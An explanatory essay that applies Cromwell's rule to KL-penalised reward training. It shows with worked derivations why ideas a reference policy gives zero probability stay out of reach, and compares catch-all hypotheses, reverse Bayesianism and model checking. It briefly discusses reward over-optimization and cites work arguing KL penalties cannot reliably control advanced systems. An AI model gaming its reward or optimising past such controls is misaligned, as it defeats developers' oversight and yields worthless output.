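# Cromwell's rule and reward training: why a reference policy's impossible ideas stay out of reach

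## Cromwell's rule and training from a reference policy

Cromwell's rule is a principle of Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Under the rule, nobody should give a claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles the matter, because a claim that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever anyone later observes. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed and named the rule in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980).

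The same arithmetic appears in an argument about AI. Developers commonly train language models to earn a high score while keeping them close to an earlier version that they trust. Suppose that this earlier version has learned to imitate expert scientists, and that the developers then reward the model for research ideas that succeed. According to the argument, no amount of reward can lead the model to an idea that the experts rule out, because their verdict acts as a prior probability of zero. The model could become very good at choosing among ideas that experts would entertain, but it would never propose one that they wouldn't. This depends on whether "rule out" means a probability of exactly zero or just a very small one. Zero and one in a billion are hard to tell apart in practice, but the arithmetic treats them completely differently.

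### Updating from two per cent and from zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the result on the left is the posterior.

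Suppose a chemist thinks a new catalyst has a 2% chance of working. Her test comes out positive for 90% of catalysts that work and 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such catalysts, 20 would work and 18 of those would test positive, while 98 of the 980 that don't work would also test positive. A positive result therefore raises her probability to 18/116, or about 16%. A second, independent positive raises it to 62%, and a third to 94%.

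Her colleague thinks it is impossible for the catalyst to work, so he starts with a probability of zero. After the first positive result, the numerator in his calculation is 0 × 0.9 and the denominator is 0.1, so his probability is still zero. It would stay at zero even after a hundred positive results. A perfect test wouldn't help either. If a useless catalyst could never pass, then he considered a positive result impossible from the start, so P(E) is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

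Log-odds make the difference easier to see. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. The chemist's 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or −1.69 in base-10 logarithms. Each positive result is nine times as likely if the catalyst works as if it doesn't, so it adds 0.95. Three of them bring her to 1.17, which is odds of about 15 to 1. Her colleague's probability of zero is minus infinity in log-odds, and adding any finite number to it still gives minus infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with odds, since 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 to 1.

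Arbital points out that the converse also holds. Someone who starts from finite log-odds will not reach infinite certainty after finitely many observations, as long as each observation carries finite weight. Such evidence can make a hypothesis's probability arbitrarily small, but never zero. A probability of zero comes either from the prior or from an observation that the hypothesis rules out, such as tails from a coin that supposedly has two heads.

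### Cromwell's letter and Lindley's moon

Cromwell's rule takes its name from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland on 3 August 1650. The English had executed Charles I, the Scots had taken up his son, and Cromwell had marched an army to Musselburgh, outside Edinburgh, where he wrote the letter. The Assembly's ministers claimed the authority of scripture for their side. In *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, which a London press printed the same year, Cromwell asked whether everything they said was therefore infallible, and begged them to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The appeal failed, and ten days later the Scottish commander, David Lesley, sent him a declaration of the grounds on which the Scots meant to fight.

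Lindley introduced the name in parentheses, in a paper he read at a symposium in Lisbon. He had noticed that the usual account of Bayesian reasoning allows a prior of zero, and he thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence". He therefore suggested that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should get probability zero, and that when it varies continuously, its probability density should never be zero. He exempted logical facts. For example, once a long enough calculation has fixed the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits can have probability zero. (Some would extend the rule to logical facts too, since people make mistakes in calculations.) Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, gives the version now in general use, which allows a probability of 1 only with a logical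 proof of truth and a probability of 0 only with a logical proof of falsehood.

Lindley's best-known illustration is in his book *Making Decisions*, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule*. He advised keeping a little probability, even one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples would not change your mind. A probability that small has almost no effect on your other beliefs until evidence arrives. One in a million is base-10 log-odds of about −6, so six independent pieces of evidence, each favouring cheese by ten to one, would bring the claim to even odds. An actual sample of cheese ought to count for much more than that.

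The 1980 paper also gives an example closer to research. A scientist watches a long string of zeros and ones and is certain that it behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. This breaks no rule of probability, but he has learned nothing from the record. A more flexible scientist lets the coin have any bias and estimates it from the record. After 100 zeros she expects another zero, but if the digits strictly alternate, she too ends up at one half, even though the next digit is obvious. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can learn the alternation but cannot fully predict a repeating block of 0, 1, 1.

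Lindley traced each of these failures to a zero in the prior. None of the scientists ever looked at the pattern in question and declared it impossible. They picked a model that had no way to express it, and the zero came along with the model. His practical advice was to go on using simple models but to stand ready to abandon them when the data look wrong, which is a different operation from updating within the model. (Statisticians sometimes also set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list".)

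He also saw that two scientists who both give some probability to a possibility will come to agree once they have suitable data. If one scientist completely rules out what the other thinks possible, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

### Policies, rewards and the penalty for departure

In machine learning, a policy is a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. A language model asked for a research idea assigns a probability to each text it might produce, and the user sees a sample from that distribution. The policy's support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. A reward is a number that scores an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Developers penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy, which is a fixed policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from an earlier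 stage.

To penalise departure they need a measure of it, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are only three ideas to choose from: refining the standard method, borrowing a method from a neighbouring field, and dropping an assumption that everyone in the field shares. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A new policy that gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 has a divergence of 0.43, in natural logarithms. If the reference had given the third idea only 0.0001, with the difference going to the second, the same new policy would have a divergence of 1.34. And if the reference had given the third idea nothing, the last term of the sum would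 divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite.

The divergence is asymmetric, which matters for the argument about experts. It stays finite when a policy drops an idea to which the reference gives substantial probability. For example, a policy that abandons the borrowed method and moves its 0.39 probability to the standard one has a divergence of about 0.50. But if a policy gives any probability, however small, to an idea to which the reference gives none, the divergence is infinite. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same behaviour in less extreme cases, where the penalty is large if the new model puts substantial probability on outputs that were unlikely under the reference.

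Developers accept this restriction because rewards are imperfect. The score often comes from another model that has learned to predict human judgments, and a policy trained hard to raise the score will find worthless outputs that score well. Practitioners call this over-optimization. Lambert lists some of its symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The reference model doesn't write like that, so staying close to it prevents most of these outputs. By Lambert's account, the KL penalty was still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026. In practice, the training program estimates the KL divergence by sampling outputs from the new model, computing each one's log probability under both models, and averaging the differences, instead of summing over all possible texts.

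The penalty is popular, but it is unclear how much it does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference policy that is a Bayesian predictor of what a trusted agent would do. It shows in theory that a KL penalty towards such a predictor cannot reliably control an advanced system, and it reports evidence from fine-tuning a language model that this result is plausibly relevant in practice. Cromwell's rule helps explain the difficulty. A predictor that obeys the rule gives some probability to conduct it has never observed, and a strong enough optimiser may use that probability to reach bad behaviour or new ideas.

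Some researchers assume that the reference policy follows the rule. The mathematical analysis in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, assumes that the reference policy, which could come from a language model or from human knowledge, gives every available action at least some fixed minimum probability above zero. No available action is then out of reach. The assumption covers only actions on a given list, which can be drawn up in advance for a website, but nobody has such a list for research ideas.

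### Imitating experts, then learning from outcomes

Training in this case has two stages. In the first, developers collect the questions expert researchers thought worth asking, the hypotheses they proposed and the methods they chose, and train a model to predict this material. The trained model is an expert-derived reference policy. When asked for an idea about a problem, it gives high probability to the kinds of ideas an expert would suggest and low probability to other kinds. The developers then freeze a copy of it.

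In the second stage, the model generates its own ideas and each one gets a numerical reward. The reward can come from running the experiment, from a panel's rating of the proposal, or from a second model's prediction of how well the idea would do. Training then raises the probability of ideas that scored well. The objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is the model's KL divergence from the frozen copy multiplied by a weight, β. The smaller β is, the further reward can pull the model away from the experts.

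Parts of this arrangement already exist in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which uses citations as the outcome. The researchers paired papers by title and abstract, labelled which of the two had the higher relative citations, and trained a judge model to predict the label. They then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for a second model that generates ideas. Citations record what happened after publication, but they are also the opinion of a research community. Expert judgment can therefore enter through both the reference policy and the reward, and a community that would never take an idea seriously would not cite it much either. The argument from Cromwell's rule concerns only the reference policy, and it is supposed to hold even if the reward is perfect and the excluded idea is the best one available.

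*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Korbak and colleagues, connects this training to Lindley's rule. It shows that the policy that best meets the objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For example, suppose the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the ideal policy is then the starting model's own distribution of texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The size of the penalty determines how far the evidence moves the policy from the reference, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* interprets a strong penalty as a modest update. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the same correspondence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for agents that act over many steps. If reward is evidence and the reference is a prior,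 then an idea to which the reference gives zero probability is in the same position as the catalyst in the colleague's calculation, and the formula for the optimum shows why.

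## Why zero stays zero

For a given input, write r(y) for the reward of an output y. Training looks for the policy π that makes this number as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference. The problem has an exact solution that can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the best policy

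Consider first only the outputs to which the reference gives some probability. Any reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Its actual sum is

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

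Now replace the denominator with Z π*(y). Since π sums to 1, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise J is to shrink the divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Both facts follow from applying log x ≤ x − 1 to each ratio π*(y)/π(y). The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z.

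Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the argument needs no calculus. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero while constraining the probabilities to sum to 1. Physicists knew the formula as the Boltzmann distribution long before language models existed, and control theorists derived it for KL-penalised problems in the 2000s. By Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. It is also called the exponential tilt because its factor exp(r/β) grows exponentially with the reward.

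If π_ref(y) is zero, the formula gives π*(y) = 0, because zero times any finite number is zero. But the derivation divides by π_ref, so it doesn't prove this case by itself. Dymetman assumes a reference that is positive everywhere, and Fan assumes one that covers every output the new policy might produce. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar assumption and explains why it matters.

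The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives probability to an output the reference rules out. No finite average reward can make up for that, and the reference itself has a finite score because it has no penalty. The best policy must therefore stay within the reference's support, where the algebra above applies. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded behaviour, caps the divergence instead of subtracting a penalty, but the conclusion is the same because an infinite divergence exceeds any cap.

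### An idea with a reward of 100

Suppose the reference policy gives research ideas A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 100, and β is 0.5.

| Idea | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 7.39 | 5.17 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 54.6 | 16.38 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 21.55, which is Z, and dividing by Z gives the last column. This policy has an average reward of 1.76 and a penalty of 0.22, for a score of 1.54. Staying with the reference would score 1.30, and always proposing B would score 1.40. Moving just 1% of the probability to C would add about 1 to the average reward, but the penalty would then include 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite. (If the reference gave C even one chance in a billion, the same reward would make it almost certain.)

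Lowering β, even to one in a million, doesn't make the best policy propose C. At 0.1, the best policy proposes B 99.99% of the time and never proposes C. As β shrinks further, the policy gets closer to always proposing B, the best idea the reference allows. But if β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and the best policy proposes C every time. Korbak and colleagues use the term "distribution collapse" for this unpenalised case, in which all the probability goes to whatever earns the highest reward.

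Developers sometimes add a bonus for entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. One might expect this to bring C back. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum with such a bonus of weight η. It is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The bonus flattens the reference by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. When η is 0.5, the probabilities of A and B become 0.36 and 0.64. C stays at zero because any positive power of zero is zero.

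If C is the only idea that works, and success earns 1 while failure earns 0, training cannot improve on the reference. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a reward that counts a problem as solved when at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the reference has no chance of success, neither does any policy with a finite penalty. They all earn the same reward, so the reference, which has no penalty, is the optimum. The paper finds that the reference is also the optimum when it always succeeds. The two success probabilities at which training changes nothing are therefore 0 and 1, the values Lindley warned against.

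### From a forbidden token to a forbidden idea

A language model doesn't choose among whole ideas. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

π_ref(y) = π_ref(w₁) × π_ref(w₂ | w₁) × π_ref(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if one of them is zero, the product is zero. If "iron" is a single token and the reference policy always gives it probability zero, then a 300-token proposal for an iron catalyst has probability zero, even if the rest of it consists of phrases that chemists use every day. The same is true of every other text that contains the token, however high its reward.

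An idea can survive even if one wording of it has probability zero, because most ideas have more than one wording. A proposal could refer to iron as "Fe" or "the metal in haemoglobin". The probability of proposing an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes such a sum for a tossed coin, where "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" report the same event. The exact result therefore excludes an idea only if the reference policy gives every wording of it probability zero, a condition that trained models may rarely meet.

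When a reference does leave out a whole cluster of similar outputs, the tilt can't create it. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, a study of how models lose old skills, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) find that a method whose target is an exponential tilt of a frozen reference can only preserve or reweight clusters the reference already contains.

### How far reward resembles evidence

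In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the evidence is the factor exp(r/β). In their appendix, they set β to 1 and introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is optimal. The probability of "yes" given an output is exp(r). Conditioning the reference policy on "yes" gives π*, and Z is the overall probability of "yes".

The resemblance is easiest to see in log-odds. For any two ideas that the reference allows, GX-Chen and colleagues give the relation

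log[π*(B)/π*(A)] = log[π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] + (r(B) − r(A))/β

In the example, the natural log odds of B against A start at −0.85. B's extra reward adds 2, which brings them to 1.15. This is the same calculation as the chemist's, with reward in place of test results. The log odds of C against B start at minus infinity, and they stay there after C's extra reward adds 196.

If the tilt factor is a likelihood of this kind, it is a probability and can't exceed 1, but the factor for A is 7.39. Korbak and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that rewards never exceed zero. Any reward with a maximum can be shifted to meet this requirement. Subtracting 100 from all three rewards in the example doesn't change the best policy, because every factor and Z shrink by the same proportion. But the factor for A drops from 7.39 to exp(−198), which is almost zero. Neither number means anything by itself,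 because only differences between rewards affect the policy.

A constant factor also cancels out of ordinary Bayesian updating, but the likelihood there comes from a different source. The chemist's 90% and 10% describe how her test behaves, and she can check them on catalysts she already understands. In reward training, developers choose the strength of the tilt. Halving β squares every factor, as if a second experiment had given the same result, though none was run. Fan therefore calls the factor a "pseudo-likelihood" and the whole operation a generalised Bayes update.

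The comparison between the reference and a prior is even weaker, because a Bayesian prior is a belief that something is true, while π_ref(y) is how often an expert, asked for an idea, would propose y. An expert may think an idea could well work but never propose it because it costs too much, needs equipment she doesn't have, or is always her second choice.

Wagner and Abend give the example of someone who has to guess how a coin will land and knows that it lands heads 60% of the time. She should guess heads every time, so she never says "tails", even though she gives it a 40% chance. A model that imitates her guesses perfectly will give "tails" a probability of zero. Using that model as a prior breaks Cromwell's rule, even though her own beliefs obey it.

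They argue more broadly that a language model's output probabilities mix up what people say with what is true. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, which fits writers' tendency to leave the obvious unsaid. They propose having the model state a probability explicitly. A model that never proposes an idea might, when asked, give it a 40% chance of working. That answer has no effect on the KL penalty, which depends only on how often the reference would produce the proposal. Lindley's advice to keep a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese is therefore not enough. The experts would also have to act on that small probability often enough for it to show in what they write.

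Researchers also disagree about whether the reference should serve as a prior. In the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, Korbak claims that the Bayesian view justifies the penalty in a principled way. One commenter replied that staying close to the original distribution felt like a hack, and that developers would do better to work out what they care about and reward that. Another answered that closeness is principled if you want a good predictor, and that it also protects against bad feedback. For a system meant to find new research ideas, the first commenter seems right about the aim, since what experts usually propose matters only as a guide to what works. The second commenter's point about bad feedback still stands, because rewards for research ideas are far from reliable.

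### Conditions on the reward and the reference

The zero result assumes finite rewards. If C's reward were infinite, the formula would multiply zero by infinity, which is undefined, much like the colleague's calculation after a perfect test. Even when every reward is finite, there may be no best policy if rewards grow without limit over infinitely many outputs. Suppose output number n has a reference probability of 1/2ⁿ and a reward of n, and β is 1. A policy that always produces output n earns n and pays a penalty of about 0.69n. The difference, about 0.31n, keeps growing with n, so no policy is best. Dymetman excludes such cases by requiring Z to be finite, which it always is when rewards have an upper limit, as they do with a pass-or-fail test or a score out of ten.

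The reference also has to stay fixed. Some algorithms limit how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, and a commenter on Korbak's post noted that with PPO, a standard algorithm of this kind, careful tuning can make the explicit KL penalty unnecessary. The reference then moves with the policy. If each update were an exact tilt of the previous policy, n updates would give a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β), which amounts to dividing β by n. Rare ideas can become much more probable this way, but an idea with zero probability stays at zero through any number of updates. To change that, developers need a reference that gives the idea some probability.

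Training only approximates π*. Korbak and colleagues note that the exact tilt may be a distribution that no setting of the model's parameters can produce, and Fan notes that many common algorithms optimise a substitute for J. The result describes the policy that training aims at, and a real system can give an output more or less probability than that policy does.

### Reversing the penalty

The penalty so far has been KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two policies:

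KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(y) log[π_ref(y) / π(y)]

Here each term is weighted by π_ref(y), so C adds nothing to the sum whatever probability the new policy gives it. The forward divergence is infinite when the new policy gives zero probability to an idea that the reference sometimes proposes. A policy can therefore leave the reference's support as long as it keeps some probability on everything the reference proposes. The divergence is still above zero, because the probability moved outside the support has to come from ideas inside it, but *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) confirms that it is finite. For example, moving a fifth of the probability to C and leaving A and B in their original proportions gives a forward divergence of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

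GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the optimum under this penalty. Each idea within the support gets

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number that can't be lower than the highest reward on offer. If an idea within the support earns that reward, nothing goes outside it. If the highest reward lies outside, set Λ equal to it and add up the probabilities of the ideas inside. When they come to less than 1, the remainder goes to the best-rewarded ideas outside.

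In the example, Λ is 100. A gets 0.35/99, or 0.0035, B gets 0.15/98, or 0.0015, and C gets the remaining 0.995. C is now almost certain, with the same reference, rewards and β that left it at zero before. Any reward above about 2.21 would give C some probability, but at 2.1 it would still get nothing, even though that is higher than B's reward.

The optimum doesn't determine how probability is divided among the best-rewarded outputs outside the support. If a fourth idea, D, also had a reference probability of zero and a reward of 100, C and D could share the 0.995 in any proportion without changing the score. That would be harmless with a perfect reward, but the outputs that a reference excludes may include strings of special characters as well as ideas that experts overlook, and a flawed reward might be highest for one of the strings. Under the forward penalty, nearly all the probability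 could then go to nonsense, which developers use a reference to prevent.

Developers may also have only a record of what the reference proposed and how each proposal turned out. That record contains no results for C, because the reference never proposed it. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* concludes that such data cannot in general identify the best policy outside the reference's support, unless results for some choices carry information about others.

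The reverse form is more common, so the argument about expert references applies to the standard objective. But a system's description may not show which form it actually uses. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing work by Tang and Munos, say that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may estimate the forward divergence even though its designers meant to use the reverse.

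## Ideas ruled out and ideas never conceived

The formula for the best policy has only one kind of zero, but people can give an idea no probability either because they have ruled it out or because they have never thought of it. A chemist who has considered iron as a catalyst and decided that it can't work could revise that judgment by following Lindley's advice to replace the zero with a small number. A chemist who has never thought of iron can't follow the advice, because she has no hypothesis to attach the number to.

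*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) builds this difference into a model of decision-making. The decision-maker has a list of acts and a list of consequences, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences therefore make four conceivable states. She may consider some of the four impossible and give them zero probability. If she then discovers a third consequence, the number of conceivable states rises to nine. Before the discovery, she had not assigned any probability, even zero, to the five new states.

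Columbus is their example of someone who discovers a new consequence. He could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for a continent he had never heard of. The speed of light is their example of a state that people could describe but had ruled out. Under Newton's mechanics, light from a moving flashlight should travel faster than usual by the speed of the flashlight. A physicist could easily describe the light arriving at its usual speed, but his theory ruled that out.

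A model trained on what experts propose will rarely or never produce either kind of idea. A dismissed idea may leave a trace, unlike one that nobody has had, because experts sometimes write down why they reject something.

### The problem of new theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen is careful, with a 1% chance of infection per dish, or careless, with a 20% chance. All five tests are positive. A careful kitchen would produce that result once in ten billion inspections, and a careless one about once in 3,000. If she started with equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

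But one in 3,000 is still very unlikely, so she wonders about the test strips. If they were contaminated, every test would come out positive whatever was in the food. Under this third hypothesis, her result has a probability of 1, which is 3,125 times its probability under the careless-kitchen hypothesis.

A sensible inspector would now suspect the strips, but she can't reach that suspicion through Bayes' rule. The probabilities of her first two hypotheses added up to 1, which left nothing for a third. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that the standard framework in effect sets the probability of an unformulated hypothesis to zero. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, and John Earman discussed it in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Clark Glymour raised a related difficulty in 1980. The five positive tests are the inspector's only reason to suspect the strips, but she has already updated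 on them, so updating on them again changes nothing.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists usually fail to think of some theories that the evidence of their day would support well. He called these theories "unconceived alternatives" and drew his main cases from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Past scientists repeatedly missed theories that their successors accepted, he argued, so present scientists are probably missing some too. This inference is weaker if today's much larger scientific community searches more thoroughly. But if Stanford is even partly right, a reference policy built from expert proposals leaves out good ideas only because no expert has thought of them.

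### Reserving belief for "none of the above"

A simple remedy is to add a hypothesis that all the others are false. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* credits the name "catchall hypothesis" to the philosopher Abner Shimony and illustrates it with the nineteenth-century debate over whether light consists of particles or waves. If the probabilities of those two theories add up to 1, one of them must be right, which nobody was entitled to assume. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked in 1906 whether light might have a different nature, and quantum physics later described light in a way that fits neither theory.

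The catch-all is one way to obey Cromwell's rule for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. When someone formulates a new theory, it takes its starting probability from the catch-all. In Earman's phrase, the theory is "shaven off" the catch-all. Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.60, theory B has 0.30, and the catch-all has 0.10. If a researcher proposes theory C and gives it 0.04, the catch-all drops to 0.06 and A and B stay the same.

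Now an experiment produces a result with probability 0.01 under A, 0.02 under B and 0.5 under C. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.020 for C, so C is now more than three times as probable as either old theory. If C had not received 0.04 from the catch-all, its probability would have stayed at zero.

C's absolute probability is harder to determine because it depends on how well the rest of the catch-all predicted the result. It is 0.020/0.032, or about 63%, if the rest of the catch-all made the result impossible, and 0.020/0.092, or about 22%, if it made the result certain. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth, since "none of the above" makes no predictions.

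Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore follow a suggestion of Shimony's and assign no probability to the catch-all hypothesis. If the inspector gives contaminated strips and a careless kitchen equal priors, she can say that contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable, but she can't say how probable either one is. All her conclusions then depend on the assumption that one of the hypotheses she has listed is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation in order to leave room for new theories.

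Their approach also avoids Earman's worry that each new theory draws on a smaller reserve of probability. If every new theory took 40% of what was left, as C did, the tenth would start with about 0.0004. New theories can't use up a catch-all that has no number, but such a catch-all also gives no basis for deciding how much probability a new theory deserves.

Shimony's tempering condition says that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. Paul Teller objected that "seriously proposed" was undefined, and that only experience could show whether serious proposals come closer to the truth than others. Shimony replied in *Vindication* that researchers tend to call a proposal serious when it arises in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. Read narrowly, this counts only proposals from people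 with credentials from successful institutions. Shimony preferred a broader reading, which admits any hypothesis reached in a way that meets those institutions' standards. A reference policy trained only on recognised experts is closer to the narrow reading.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's theory has no catch-all, and a new possibility takes its probability from all the old ones in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, A and B would then start at 0.667 and 0.333. If C again gets 0.04, they drop to 0.64 and 0.32, and A is still twice as probable as B.

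They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs ordinary updating backwards. If an experiment later ruled out C, Bayes' rule would divide the other two probabilities by 0.96 and return them to 0.667 and 0.333. Reverse Bayesianism also applies when someone learns that a state she had considered impossible can happen, so it covers the speed of light example as well as the Columbus one. It lets a probability rise from zero, which Bayes' rule never does. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also eliminate states the decision-maker had thought possible.

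The ratios shouldn't always stay the same, though. Suppose a chemist prefers theory A to theory B because B seems unable to explain a by-product of the reaction. While working out theory C, she notices a route to the by-product that B would allow too. She now has a reason to raise B relative to A. A defender of the rule could answer that she has learned both a new theory and a new fact about B, and that the rule covers only the first. That is fair, but in real research the two often arrive together, because a new theory tends to change how people see the old ones.

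### Checking the model and replacing it

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think that working statisticians have another way to escape a bad prior: they can throw the model away. An idealised Bayesian agent can learn only by updating, so its beliefs always stay within the support of its prior. The statistician uses this agent as a tool and knows that her model is wrong in some respects.

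They also describe what happens to an agent whose prior leaves out the truth. Let d(θ) be the KL divergence per observation between the true process and hypothesis θ, and let d* be the smallest such divergence in the prior's support. After n observations, under fairly mild conditions, the agent's beliefs are approximately

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × exp(−n [d(θ) − d*])

Bayesian updating is an exponential tilt of the prior, with closeness to the truth as the reward and 1/n as β, where n is the number of observations. More data concentrates belief on the best hypothesis in the prior's support, which may still be a bad one. The agent doesn't notice, because it gives zero probability to the data that would expose the problem.

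Gelman and Shalizi don't think a catch-all solves this. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post about the statistician, reproduces an exchange in which one speaker says a "something else" hypothesis is workable as long as you can honestly consider it rather improbable. Gelman and Shalizi can't meet that condition, because every model in social science is false, which makes "something else" practically certain from the start. Even a catch-all that starts with a small probability can end up with most of it. Suppose the food inspector had given "something else" 1%, split the rest equally between her two kitchens, and assumed that under "something else" each test is like a coin toss. Five positives would then have a probability of 1/32 under the catch-all, and its share would jump from 1% to about 66%. That figure depends almost entirely on the coin-toss assumption, which she made up.

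They recommend checking the model instead. The statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data, compares the simulations with the real data, and changes the model if the two differ in a way that matters. For example, they once studied how income affected voting in the American states. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit the survey responses, so they let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

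This kind of check doesn't need a rival theory. By the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although they had nothing to replace it with. The inspector could likewise have seen that carelessness explained the results poorly, without having another explanation, by simulating careless kitchens and seeing how rarely all five dishes tested positive.

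Salmon hoped to use Bayes' rule to describe how scientists choose between whole paradigms. Gelman and Shalizi reply that this implies "a truly remarkable form of Platonism", because scientists would need to have given every later paradigm some probability before they encountered it. This is a strong objection to Salmon's account as a description of scientists, but it doesn't show where the replacement for a failed model comes from. The statistician can learn from a failed check that something is wrong, and sometimes roughly where, but she has to think of a better model herself.

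In reward training, the policy is in the agent's position and the developers are in the statistician's. The developers can compare what the reference policy proposes with ideas that turned out to work, and decide that they need a different reference. The training objective can't do this because it treats the reference as fixed.

### Giving every computable hypothesis a price

Another response is to include from the start every hypothesis that a computer can express. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed what people now call a universal prior. It represents each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Each hypothesis then has some probability above zero, and simpler ones, which have shorter programs, have more.

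Under a universal prior, a strange hypothesis gets a low probability instead of zero. If it takes 100 more bits to write than its rival, it starts at odds of about 1 to 10³⁰ and reaches even odds after 100 independent observations that each favour it by two to one. One of Lindley's scientists could not fully predict a repeating block of 0, 1, 1 because her model had no way to express it. A short program can print this block forever, so someone with a universal prior would soon learn to predict it.

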